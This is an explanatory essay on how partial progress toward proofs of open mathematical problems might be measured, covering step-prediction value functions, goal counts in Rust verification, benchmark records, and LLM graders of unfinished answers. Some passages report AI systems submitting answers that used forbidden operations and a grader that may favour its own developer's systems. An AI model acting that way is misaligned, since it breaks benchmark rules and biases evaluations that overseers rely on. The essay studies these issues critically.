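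They tested it on 8,820 positions from theorems outside the training data. It predicted the exact number of steps 75.8% of the time, and its average error was 3.15 steps. Exact predictions have no error, so the other quarter must have been off by about 13 steps on average. For proofs of more than 20 steps, the wrong predictions were off by about 23. Without the earlier commands as input, accuracy fell to 62.5%, perhaps because those commands reveal the overall strategy.

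George and colleagues then used the predictions to guide ReProver's search. At each stage, the search extends the partial proof s with the highest score

$$C(s) = \alpha N(s) + (1 - \alpha) P(s), \qquad N(s) = -\frac{2\,\hat{n}(s)}{N_{\max}}$$

where n̂ is the predicted number of remaining steps, N_max is the largest number of steps from any position, and P is the log-probability that ReProver gave to the commands so far. The weight α sets how much the prediction counts.

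| Weight on predicted steps (α) | Mathlib test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The predictions helped when used to adjust ReProver's own preferences. The improvement was larger than the effect of using fewer samples, since the search with α = 0.2 proved 42.9% of the theorems with a quarter of the usual number of sampled commands. But a search that relied on predicted steps alone proved fewer than half as many theorems as one that ignored them.

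The training data may explain this. Every label came from a position on a finished proof, so the training set contained no dead ends. In Lean, a legal command can leave a goal that cannot be proved. For example, a solver proving "n is even or n is odd" may choose the first half, which leaves the goal "n is even", and that is false for n = 3. The true number of remaining steps is then infinite, but the model still has to output a finite number. One screenshot from George and colleagues seems to show something similar. Lean had failed to read part of a theorem and put an error placeholder where the conclusion should be, and the model predicted one remaining step.

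A prediction of 12 steps means that ReProver needed about 12 more commands from similar positions when it found a proof. This limit matters less on the Mathlib test, because people had already proved all the theorems and ReProver could prove about two in five on its own. On an open problem, the model has to extrapolate from much easier theorems. Its training proofs averaged ten steps, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a length in the thousands.

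### AlphaProof's version

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a much larger Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean and depends on a similar prediction. Its value function estimates the number of commands left, as a negative number, rather than the probability of success. The search converts an estimate of n remaining commands into a score of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, so a position one command from the end scores 1 and a position 70 commands away scores about 0.5.

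The labels come from human-written proofs in Mathlib, which supplied about 300,000 pairs of a position and the next command, and from AlphaProof's own proofs. During its main training, AlphaProof attempted about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. AlphaProof learned from the proofs it found and discarded the failed attempts.

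These labels cover far more mathematics than ReProver's, and they improve as the prover does. AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, so it can get training data from a false statement by proving its negation. But a statement that neither people nor the system has settled supplies no labels. The training schedule widens this gap slightly by giving lower priority to statements that stay unsolved after repeated attempts.

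The estimates can still be useful on such a statement. A position near the end of an unfinished proof may look like positions near the end of many finished ones, and a search that favours it will sometimes be right. But nobody can tell from the estimate whether the unfinished proof has a hard part that none of the finished ones had.

### Obligations closed

Counting closed goals is simpler than prediction and needs no labels from finished proofs. Proof software lists the goals that remain, so a program can count how many the solver has closed.

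*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a count for programs written in Rust. A checker called Verus tries to prove that a program meets its specification, and its report ends with a line such as "5 verified, 2 errors". When a program fails this check, existing repair systems ask a language model to fix one type of error at a time, mostly in a fixed order of priority. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to choose which type to fix next.

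To get training data, they started from a faulty program, tried a repair for every reported type of error, and did the same with each resulting program, for up to five rounds. They then compared the routes through this tree:

1. A route that ends in a verified program beats one that doesn't.
2. If both end in a verified program, the one with fewer rounds wins.
3. If neither does, the one whose last program has more verified obligations wins, with ties going to the one with fewer errors.

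Only the third rule measures partial progress, and it decided most of the cases in which some route beat the one that followed the fixed order. This happened in 230 of the 718 trees that offered a choice. In 39 of these, the better route verified a program and the fixed order didn't. In 28, both verified one, but the better route took fewer rounds. In the other 163, no route verified a program, and the better route only had a higher count.

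The count can be misleading, as Jiang and colleagues show with a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The program starts with five verified obligations and one error. Repairing errors in the fixed order leaves it at that count for all five rounds, apparently one error from success. On the successful route, the system reaches a point where one repair gives six verified obligations and three errors, and another gives five verified and two errors. The first scores higher, but only the second leads to a verified program, even though the second also scores worse than the starting program.

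The successful route ends with nine verified obligations, although the first report listed six results in total. Repairs add new assertions to a program, and Verus presumably has to check those too. A solver can therefore raise the number of verified obligations by adding something easy to prove. The share of obligations verified has the same problem, because the total changes along the way.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trained model by replaying its choices on 1,270 recorded trees. It verified 194 programs, compared with 185 for the fixed order, gaining 12 and losing 3. These are finished proofs, so the gain doesn't depend on trusting the count, but it is small and comes from recordings rather than live runs. In 64 trees, nothing verified but a higher count was available, and the model reached a higher count than the fixed order in 19 of them. The recordings can't show whether those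 19 programs were any nearer to verification.

### Nine easy goals and one hard one

Suppose a solver splits Goldbach's conjecture into ten goals. Each of the first nine is to show that one even number from 4 to 20 is the sum of two primes, and the tenth is to show the same for every even number above 20. She proves the first nine immediately by writing 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and so on up to 20 = 3 + 17.

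By checking nine numbers, she has closed nine of her ten goals, or 90%. The tenth is exactly as hard as the conjecture, since anyone who proved it could add her nine lines to complete the proof. If she had checked 99 numbers, she would have closed 99% of her goals. The count is accurate, since a proof assistant would accept the split and all of the easy proofs.

This attempt looks very different depending on how the goals are added up. Suppose, for illustration, that each easy goal takes two commands and the hard one takes 400.

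| Measure | Before closing the nine easy goals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goals closed | 0% | 90% |
| Total commands left | 418 | 400 |
| Commands left on the longest branch | 400 | 400 |

Hubert and colleagues use the rule in the last row. When a command in AlphaProof splits a goal into several, the value of the position is the value of its hardest part. They say the sum would be more natural, but that using the hardest part encourages the system to split goals into parts of balanced difficulty. The Goldbach split does not improve the value under this rule, because its hardest part is as long as the original.

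AlphaProof's search also gives priority to the hardest unproved parts of a split, which are those with the lowest scores. It would choose the hard goal, which is 400 commands from the end and scores about 0.02, over an easy one that is two commands away and scores 0.99. This is sensible because all of the parts have to be proved, and effort spent on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one fails.

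The rule needs an estimate for the hard goal, though, and nobody knows how many commands a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would take. If the system guessed 15, it would treat the whole attempt as nearly finished. Even a correct length may not reflect difficulty, since a short proof can be very hard to find.

Counting closed goals measures progress better when the goals are alike. Once Appel and Haken had a complete list of arrangements and a test that every one would pass, the share they had checked would have been a good guide to the work left. Haken had earlier solved 198 of 200 cases of another conjecture but never completed the proof. A solver usually finds out whether the remaining cases are like the solved ones by trying them.

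### Better bounds and constructions

Some problems have their own scale for scoring solutions. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these in HorizonMath. The program that checks a submitted object also computes its score, and the paper ranks objects that beat the published record by how much they improve on it. The record and the checking program replace the labels used elsewhere.

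The most common problems in HorizonMath have no such scale. They require an exact formula for a number that researchers can compute only approximately, and the checking program requires agreement to as many as 20 decimal places. Matching 12 places doesn't mean a formula is nearly right. For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, but it isn't a whole number. Even formulas that pass the numerical check can break the rules. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 answers that agreed numerically but used forbidden operations, such as numerical integration.

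Problems about whether an object exists are pass or fail. One such problem is to find three 10 × 10 Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, such that overlaying any two produces all 100 ordered pairs of symbols. A solver could measure progress by counting the different pairs that two squares produce, but that count can never be exactly 99.

1. Suppose they did. Then one pair, (a, b), appears twice and one pair is missing.
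2. The symbol a appears ten times in the first square. Since (a, b) uses two of those places, some pair beginning with a is missing.
3. In the same way, some pair ending with b is missing.
4. Only one pair is missing, so it must be (a, b), which appears twice. This is a contradiction.

So the last improvement has to be a jump from 98 or fewer to 100, and a solver at 98 can't finish by repairing one pair at a time.

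Where a real scale exists, it matters whether anyone knows where it ends.

| Problem | Published record | Known limit on any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rows of six whole numbers, each starting at 0, with all differences within rows distinct; make the largest number small | 112 | 105 |
| 128 thin triangles with different slopes; make the area they cover small | 0.1148 | 0.038 |
| Growth rate of the diagonal Ramsey numbers; prove a small upper bound | 3.7992 | 1.414 |

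The first limit comes from counting differences. Each row of six numbers has 15 differences, so seven rows have 105. These are all different positive whole numbers, and none exceeds the largest entry, so that entry is at least 105. A solver who reaches 111 can therefore improve on it at most six times.

The triangles are more typical. Each is one unit long, 1/128 wide at one end and pointed at the other, and the solver may slide them up and down so that they overlap. GPT-5.4 Pro found an arrangement covering 0.1091, which is 4.9% less than the record. The limit comes from asking how much any two triangles can overlap. If their slopes differ by k/128, the shared area is at most 1/(128(k + 2)). Writing Rᵢ for the triangles and E for the area they cover together, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

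$$E \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sum_i |R_i|\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} |R_i \cap R_j|} \;\ge\; \frac{0.25}{6.53} \approx 0.038$$

The smallest possible area is therefore between 0.038 and 0.109. If it is close to 0.109, the new arrangement closed nearly all of the gap that was left. If it is close to 0.038, the arrangement closed only about 7%. So the arrangement is certainly an improvement, but we don't know what share of the gap it closed.

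The method may also be unable to solve the whole problem. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a program that repeatedly adjusted the 128 positions to shrink the area, although Wang and colleagues had meant to leave out problems that standard numerical optimisation could solve. Such a program can find better arrangements and might find the best one, but it can't show that no better one exists, because that requires a proof about all possible arrangements.

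The Ramsey problem has a similar difficulty. The number R(k, k) is the size of the smallest group that must contain k people who all know one another or k people who are all strangers. For large k, it grows at least as fast as 1.414ᵏ and at most as fast as 4ᵏ, and in 2023 mathematicians first proved an upper bound with a base below 4. A 2024 paper reached 3.7992 by optimising the method of that proof. Optimising a fixed method can only lower the bound to that method's limit, which may be far above the true growth rate. In the same way, checking the Riemann hypothesis by computer up to greater heights could lower the bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant without ever bringing it to zero. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the Ramsey record, which is a real result about Ramsey numbers whether or not it helps anyone find the true growth rate.

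If the goal is a better record, improving the record is progress by definition. The improvement is a stand-in only when people use it to estimate how near they are to the final answer.

### Success on easier relatives

A solver stuck on a hard problem often tries special cases, weaker statements or similar problems. Her success rate on these could measure her progress, and a proof assistant could check it without a solution to the original problem.

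AlphaProof comes closest to trying this. For a problem that ordinary search can't solve, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants in Lean, including simplifications, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then trains on these variants together with the original problem. Hubert and colleagues report how often this training led to proofs of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

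| Subject | Solved by search alone (12 chip-hours per problem) | Solved after training on variants (500 chip-days per problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 53.1% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 61.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 13.5% | 20.3% |

Training on variants used 1,000 times as much computation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the variants. It also doesn't show whether a rising success rate on the variants predicts a proof of the original, which is the question that matters here and seems to be untested.

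The combinatorics results are a reason for caution about treating success on variants as progress on the original problem. About 80% of those problems stayed unsolved after training, although AlphaProof presumably settled many of their variants. The system already records the outcomes of recent attempts on each variant, so Hubert and colleagues could test whether success rates after the first day of training predict which originals it later solves.

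The choice of relatives would matter a lot. A solver can use a calculator to show that n⁴ + 4 is composite in the first thousand cases without knowing how to prove the rest. The same claim about n⁴ + 34 looks almost identical, but it fails at n = 5. AlphaProof's developers pick promising variants by how similar the texts of two statements are, and n⁴ + 34 would score highly by that measure.

A generalisation can be much more informative. The number n⁴ + 4m⁴ factors as (n² − 2nm + 2m²)(n² + 2nm + 2m²), and a solver who proves this can set m = 1 and finish the original problem. But proving a statement that implies the original solves the problem, so it is no longer useful to count it as success on an easier one. A useful measure needs related statements that are weak enough to be within reach but strong enough to need the missing idea. Choosing them without a solution means guessing what that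 idea is. Farmer's test helps rule out bad choices, because a special case that would hold just as well if the conjecture were false probably doesn't involve the main difficulty.

### What each measure assumes about the missing solution

The measures are listed here from the fewest assumptions to the most.

| Measure | What it assumes about the missing solution |
|---|---|
| Improvement on a record | Nothing, if the record is the goal; otherwise, that the same method can reach the end |
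| Goals closed | It follows the split that the solver chose, and the parts are about equally hard |
| Success on easier relatives | It uses ideas that also solve the relatives |
| Predicted steps remaining | It exists, and is about as long as the proofs that people or provers found from similar positions |

A rollout-based measure would come last, because it assumes a prover that already finds the solution some of the time.

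The measures with the fewest assumptions are the easiest to trust, but they give the least information about how far away a solution is. Anyone can confirm that the triangles cover an area of 0.1091, but they can't work out from that number how much further the area could shrink. A prediction of 12 remaining steps does estimate the distance, but on an open problem nobody can check it until somebody finishes a proof.

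## How graders judge partial progress on open problems

A mathematician reading an unfinished proof can often tell, without calculating anything, whether it is nearly done or missing the hard part. Researchers now ask language models to make similar judgments about attempts at unsolved problems.

### A scale for unfinished answers

Li and colleagues gave the 82 open problems in OpenProblemBench to seven AI systems. Each system had up to 12 hours per problem, could run programs but not use the internet, and submitted one final answer. Four of the seven systems (GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max) then independently graded all 574 answers, including their own, for a total of 2,296 reviews.

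A grader lists what the problem requires and checks the answer against that list. The grader is allowed to redo a calculation but not to supply a lemma that the answer lacks. It then gives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Definition |
|---|---|
| Solved | The answer meets every requirement |
| Breakthrough | It resolves a central obstacle and substantially changes the remaining work |
| Nontrivial | It settles a meaningful family of cases, improves a bound, or makes a useful reduction that removes part of the difficulty |
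| Trivial | It applies a standard result directly or settles an easy special case |
| Unsolved | It establishes nothing relevant beyond what the problem supplied |

Of the 2,288 reviews that reached a verdict, 149 gave "solved" and only 44 gave "unsolved". The other 92% gave one of three middle levels, with 768 trivial, 1,252 nontrivial and 75 breakthrough verdicts. Eight more reviews reached no verdict. Almost every answer to an open problem proves something, so most of the information is in the middle levels. Li and colleagues call nontrivial and breakthrough progress "substantive".

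A grader can check whether an answer meets some parts of these definitions without having a solution to the problem. To see whether a bound improves on the published one, it needs only the literature and a valid proof of the new bound. But to decide whether an answer "resolves a central obstacle", it must judge what the central obstacle is, and on an open problem that judgment is a conjecture.

### Agreement on "solved" and on progress

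Li and colleagues report that ten problems had an answer that all four graders called solved, and eighteen had an answer that at least one grader called solved. They also report the share of each system's unsolved answers that each grader called substantive. For Qwen3.8-Max, this share ranged from 60.0% when Kimi K3 graded to 90.7% when GLM-5.3 graded.

These figures don't show that graders agree fairly well on solutions and poorly on progress. The first pair counts problems on which at least one of seven systems did well, while the second gives shares of one system's answers. Shares also don't show which answers each grader chose, so two graders could both call 60% of the answers substantive and still disagree about most of them. And because "solved" verdicts are rare, the share of them can't differ by 30 points between graders, however much they disagree.

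The published counts allow a fairer comparison. Each cell below gives the number of the 82 answers that the grader called solved, followed by the number it called solved or substantive.

| System | Graded by GPT-5.6 Sol | By Kimi K3 | By GLM-5.3 | By Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15, 77 | 13, 62 | 9, 73 | 9, 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 57 | 6, 38 | 5, 61 | 5, 51 |
| Kimi K3 | 3, 74 | 7, 49 | 5, 66 | 5, 54 |
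| Qwen3.8-Max | 2, 60 | 7, 52 | 7, 75 | 6, 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1, 59 | 6, 48 | 6, 58 | 5, 41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1, 75 | 4, 42 | 3, 54 | 4, 38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1, 20 | 2, 22 | 3, 33 | 2, 18 |

Li and colleagues also report how the four graders' votes fell on individual answers from GPT-6 Astra, the most successful system. All four graders called eight of its 82 answers solved, one to three called another seven solved, and none called the other 67 solved, so they split on seven answers. They must have split on at least 15 when judging whether an answer was at least substantive, because GPT-5.6 Sol said yes to 77 answers and Kimi K3 to only 62. The same graders therefore agreed less about progress than about solutions on the same set of answers.

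The agreement on solutions is also weaker than it seems from the total of 75 out of 82, since most of the 75 are clear failures. All four graders saw a solution in only 8 of the 15 cases where at least one did.

The choice of grader can change the ranking of systems. GPT-5.6 Sol graded 75 of GLM-5.3-Flash's answers and 77 of GPT-6 Astra's as solved or substantive. When Qwen3.8-Max graded the same answers, the counts were 38 and 65.

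GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 "solved" verdicts to the two systems made by OpenAI, its own developer, and 8 to the other five systems combined. The other graders gave 14 to 19 to the OpenAI systems and 22 to 26 to the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour arguments written in its own family's style, or it may catch errors in the other systems' answers that the other graders miss. Someone would have to check the mathematics to know which explanation is right and whose verdicts to trust.

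Li and colleagues say that their results are model judgements, that the graders may share errors, and that blinded experts should review a sample, which nobody has yet done. In one of their cases, a problem about counting flows on surfaces, Kimi K3 tested its program against a brute-force program. The two agreed, but both used the same incorrect convention, and the mistake was found only through an unrelated identity.

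Studies outside mathematics suggest that vague criteria make this worse. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model graders agreed with three people 88% as much as the people agreed with one another on questions with checkable answers, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective scales. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had two models mark 26 answers. The models' rankings correlated at 0.81 on a criterion that involved counting sources, but hardly at all on the most general criterion. "Meets every requirement" is closer to the checkable kind of criterion, and "resolves a central obstacle" is closer to the vague kind.

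Concrete criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. Graders also recorded whether an answer claimed more than its argument supported, which mostly concerns validity. Kimi K3 found such overclaims in 13 of GLM-5.3's 82 answers, while GLM-5.3 found them in 59 when grading its own work.

### One case: the entropy of ice on general graphs

One of the physics problems shows what graders have to decide. In an ice crystal, each oxygen atom is linked to four others, with a hydrogen atom on each link. Two of these hydrogens are close to the atom, and the other two are closer to its neighbours. If each link is drawn as an arrow pointing to the oxygen nearest its hydrogen, every atom has two arrows pointing in and two pointing out. Linus Pauling estimated how many such arrangements exist. The problem generalises this to any graph in which each of n vertices has d neighbours, with d even. An arrangement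 is allowed if every vertex has as many arrows pointing in as out.

Pauling's argument, applied to such a graph, goes like this:

1. The graph has nd/2 links, so there are 2^(nd/2) ways to draw the arrows.
2. If the arrows at one vertex are random, they balance with probability C(d, d/2)/2ᵈ, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the d links.
3. Treat the n vertices as independent and multiply.

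The logarithm of the result, divided by n, is the estimate of the residual entropy:

$$\hat\rho_d = \log\binom{d}{d/2} - \frac{d}{2}\log 2$$

Step 3 is wrong, because each link belongs to two vertices. In a graph of five vertices, all linked to one another, d is 4 and there are 24 allowed arrangements. The true value is (log 24)/5 ≈ 0.636 and the estimate is 0.405. With nine vertices, d is 8 and there are 3,230,080 allowed arrangements. The true value is 1.665 and the estimate is 1.476, so the error falls from 0.230 to 0.189. The open problem is whether the error always goes to zero as d grows, however many vertices the graph has.

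| System | What it established | What remained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The error is at most of order ((log d)/d)^(1/3), for every n | Nothing, according to all four graders | Solved |
| Qwen3.8-Max | The error goes to zero if log log n grows more slowly than d^(1/3) | Larger graphs | Nontrivial |
| Kimi K3 | A way to count arrangements in a family of graphs that known theorems don't cover | An unproved estimate that the argument needs | Nontrivial |
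| GLM-5.3-Flash | An exact rewriting of the count as a sum of positive terms | A bound on that sum for every n | Nontrivial |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Approximations, and exact counts for a structured family | An estimate that holds for every n | Trivial |

Qwen3.8-Max gave these verdicts, including the one on its own answer. It also gave "nontrivial" to GPT-5.6 Sol and to GLM-5.3, which had built an explicit model of the problem but had not found an estimate that held for every size.

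To a grader who has only the four unfinished answers and no solution, Qwen3.8-Max's result would seem to solve most of the problem, judging by the share of graphs it covers. The condition concerns growth, so it sets no exact limit for a given d, but the range is vast. At d = 1,000, the cube root of d is 10, and a graph with log log n = 10 has a number of vertices about 9,600 digits long.

What remains is nevertheless as hard as the whole problem, and a grader can prove this. Take any graph and put many separate copies of it side by side. Every vertex still has d neighbours, and the entropy per vertex is unchanged, because the number of arrangements for k copies is the k-th power of the number for one. The combined graph can be as large as we like. So a proof that covered only the enormous graphs would cover the small ones too. (This relies on the graphs not having to be connected, and the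 problem as Li and colleagues describe it has no such requirement.)

The result still shows that if the error fails to vanish for some family of graphs, those graphs must contain enormous connected pieces. But it would hold even if the estimate did fail for such pieces, so it does badly on the test that Farmer's objection to the Jensen polynomials suggests. A grader who thinks the size of these pieces is the central difficulty could reasonably call the result an easy special case, while one who cares more about whether the theorem is new and covers a meaningful family could also reasonably call it nontrivial.

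GLM-5.3-Flash's rewriting is valid because its link to the original problem is exact. As with any reduction, graders must also judge whether it removes part of the difficulty, which here depends on whether the new sum is easier to bound. The sum's terms are positive and can't cancel one another, which often helps, but the system did not find a bound that held for every size.

The hardest attempts to tell apart are those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both worked on structured families, and both lacked the same general kind of estimate. But Kimi K3 seems to have chosen its family to lie outside the known theorems. This is a good reason to give it a higher mark, because we learn little about the unsolved cases from one that existing methods already handle. A grader could only notice this difference by comparing both families with the published conditions.

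GPT-6 Astra's record of its own work includes several similar attempts, some with bounds that did not shrink to zero and others that covered only special cases. The model then separated a small set of exceptional directions in the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues of its matrix of links) and controlled the rest with an estimate independent of n. If its proof is right, the missing idea was a representation that does not depend on n, which none of the other answers had.

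### Research threads labelled afterwards

*CROWDMATH* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) examines people's unfinished work on unsolved problems. It draws on the CrowdMath programme, run since 2016 by MIT PRIMES and the website Art of Problem Solving, in which school and university students work with mentors in public forum threads. The researchers turned these discussions into 164 chains of posts, each leading from a problem to a completed result. Experts labelled each post by its role, such as making progress, completing a proof, making a serious error or finding someone else's error.

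Six language models did two tasks. In the first, a model read the earlier posts and one new post, then labeled the new post's role as progress, result, erroneous, or finding an error. In the second, it picked the real next post from four candidates.

| Task | Range for the six models | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a post (macro-F1) | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.19 for always answering "result" |
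| Role of a post (accuracy) | 29% to 39% | 60% for always answering "result" |
| Next post (accuracy) | 83% to 88% | 25% for guessing, 56% for matching words |

Macro-F1 averages the scores for the four roles with equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common role. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.42.

The gap between the tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The three wrong candidates in the second task came from other discussions in the same year, often on other topics, and a program that only compared vocabulary got more than half of the questions right. So a model can recognise what comes next in a conversation without knowing which posts matter.

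The test included 164 finished results. Six models judged each one, and in 582 of the 984 judgements they classified a finished result as only progress. In 30% of these errors, the model's stated reason was that the post did not settle the original problem. In 17%, it was the informal style, described with phrases such as "not rigorous", even when the mathematics was complete.

Part of the first complaint is fair. The annotators counted any new finding established in the discussion as a "result", but the published prompt doesn't specify which finding to judge a post against. A post that fully proves a lemma is both a finished result and partial progress on the open problem, so a model could understand the post and still choose a different label from the annotators. Judging progress here requires stating the target as well as the solver.

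Ambiguity can't explain the remaining mistakes, the 28% of mislabelled finished results that models called erroneous. In 89% of these cases, the model pointed to what it believed was a specific mistake, and 55% came from chains whose results later appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. Some of the objections may be right, since an early post may contain a slip that was fixed before publication, but probably not most. These are failures to judge validity, and the models didn't need to know the future to avoid them.

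The annotators assigned the "progress" label with hindsight. They read each thread once to list every result that the discussion established, then again to label posts by their contribution to those results. A post counted as "progress" because it helped to prove one of them. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that the data therefore omit false starts, abandoned ideas and dead ends. The labels resemble those of George and colleagues, whose model learned to predict remaining steps from finished proofs alone. The labels can show which steps belonged to a successful route, but not how a promising step on a failed route looked at the time.

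Two experts who knew the results mostly agreed when they independently labelled all 298 posts from 2024. Of the 20 posts that at least one expert said had a role in a result, they labelled 16 identically, and they never disagreed about whether a post completed a proof. However, 2024 supplied only 5 of the 164 chains, and a single annotator labelled each of the other years.

### Does grading progress require hindsight?

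The annotators agreed after a solution had been found, while the model graders disagreed before there was one. So perhaps progress can only be graded once somebody has solved the problem.

An episode from First Proof supports this view. Abouzaid and colleagues had problem contributors write down beforehand how hard their problems were. For problem 7, Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors had defined a new kind of geometric space and wanted to know whether it was always contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk to a point within itself. In a contractible space, every loop and every sphere can be shrunk to a point. They proved this for loops in their spaces in about an hour. They then spent two or three hours trying to adapt the proof to spheres, gave up, looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Until then, the theorem about loops had looked like the first stage of a proof, even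 to the people who understood the space best.

A step can also gain value later in an argument. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that works on conjectures in optimisation. In one case, the system assumed that a function's curvature had a fixed bound everywhere, then found a counterexample with its own test. It kept a weaker bound that held only near the function's minimum. This bound became useful only much later, when the system showed that the algorithm's path stayed close enough to the minimum for the bound to apply. A grader who read the work just after the counterexample would have seen the weaker bound as a leftover from a failed attempt.

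Miao and colleagues' evaluation has the same asymmetry. They wrote 331 hidden checkpoints for 51 problems with published proofs, so a grader can see how far an attempt got. Their six open cases have no proofs to base checkpoints on, so reviewers judge the conclusions against the original question. A theorem that depends on an extra condition counts as only partial progress unless the question allows the condition or the solver proves it.

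Olympiad grading gives more evidence that a reference solution helps graders. In *RefGrader* (2025), a model that marked proofs in one pass could tell perfect proofs from imperfect ones, but it almost never gave a mark below 3. No cut-off on its marks reliably separated attempts with some progress from those with none. The model could separate them when it was given a reference solution and a marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), human experts also had both. They gave marks from 0 to 7, and had to discuss any two marks that differed by more than one point until they agreed on whether the proof was incorrect, partial, nearly complete or correct.

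An expert's approval of an idea may not predict much about whether it will lead to a proof. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory*, Kulkarni, Chakraborty and Bagga (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.1 two questions about numbering the vertices of a graph, one solved and one open. A specialist called the model's ideas on the solved question appropriate, and they led to a correct proof. The specialist also found its ideas on the open question reasonable and in line with real research directions, though some needed refinement, but the model made no progress toward a solution. With one specialist and two questions, the study shows only that an expert can approve of ideas that don't lead to a proof.

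Specialists do sometimes judge correctly that an approach is promising, as Heesch did with reducible arrangements. Most of the reviewers who called ProofCouncil's outputs useful partial progress had posed the problems themselves and knew what earlier attempts had achieved. The First Proof referees noticed that AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step. To notice this, a reader has to know which step is hardest, and referees of a new argument often do.

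Grading in hindsight has its own bias toward whatever the first solution happened to use. If two routes would both have worked and somebody finished one of them, the steps along the other look like wasted effort, although they may have brought their solver just as close to a solution. The dead ends missing from CrowdMath probably include some steps like these.

The disagreement becomes smaller if progress means a better chance of success. A grader who calls an attempt promising is then making a forecast, and one failure doesn't refute a forecast of 60%. For example, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed problem 8 to First Proof, gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60 to 70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40 to 50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly. They knew the solution when they wrote this, and a single problem can't show whether their percentages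 were good. Over many problems, though, we could check whether attempts with higher forecasts succeeded more often once the outcomes were known. A grader who passes this test can then be used on problems that are still open.

OpenProblemBench contains a very small test of this kind, though Li and colleagues did not present it as one. They ran Qwen3.8-Max twice on all 82 problems, with different software operating the model each time, and GLM-5.3 graded both runs. Four problems were solved in only one run, and in all four cases the unsuccessful attempt was graded "breakthrough".

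| Verdict on an unsolved attempt | Attempts in both runs | Problem solved in the other run |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 10 | 4 |
| Anything lower | 142 | 0 |

We would expect this if "breakthrough" marked attempts that the same solver had a fair chance of completing. But the test covers only four problems, and GLM-5.3 supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes, with no check on its judgments. It may have read two similar arguments and accepted one of them.

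A better test would use problems that somebody has since solved. *OpenFrontiers* includes 110 questions that remained open into 2026 and now have a known solution, 85 of them with an independently checked Lean proof or exact certificate. Researchers could collect the partial results that existed before each solution, ask specialists who haven't seen the solution to rate them, and compare the ratings with what happened next. Such specialists would be hard to find for famous problems. Using models as graders would also require care, because a recent model's training data may include the solution, and for 55 of the 110 questions the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics.
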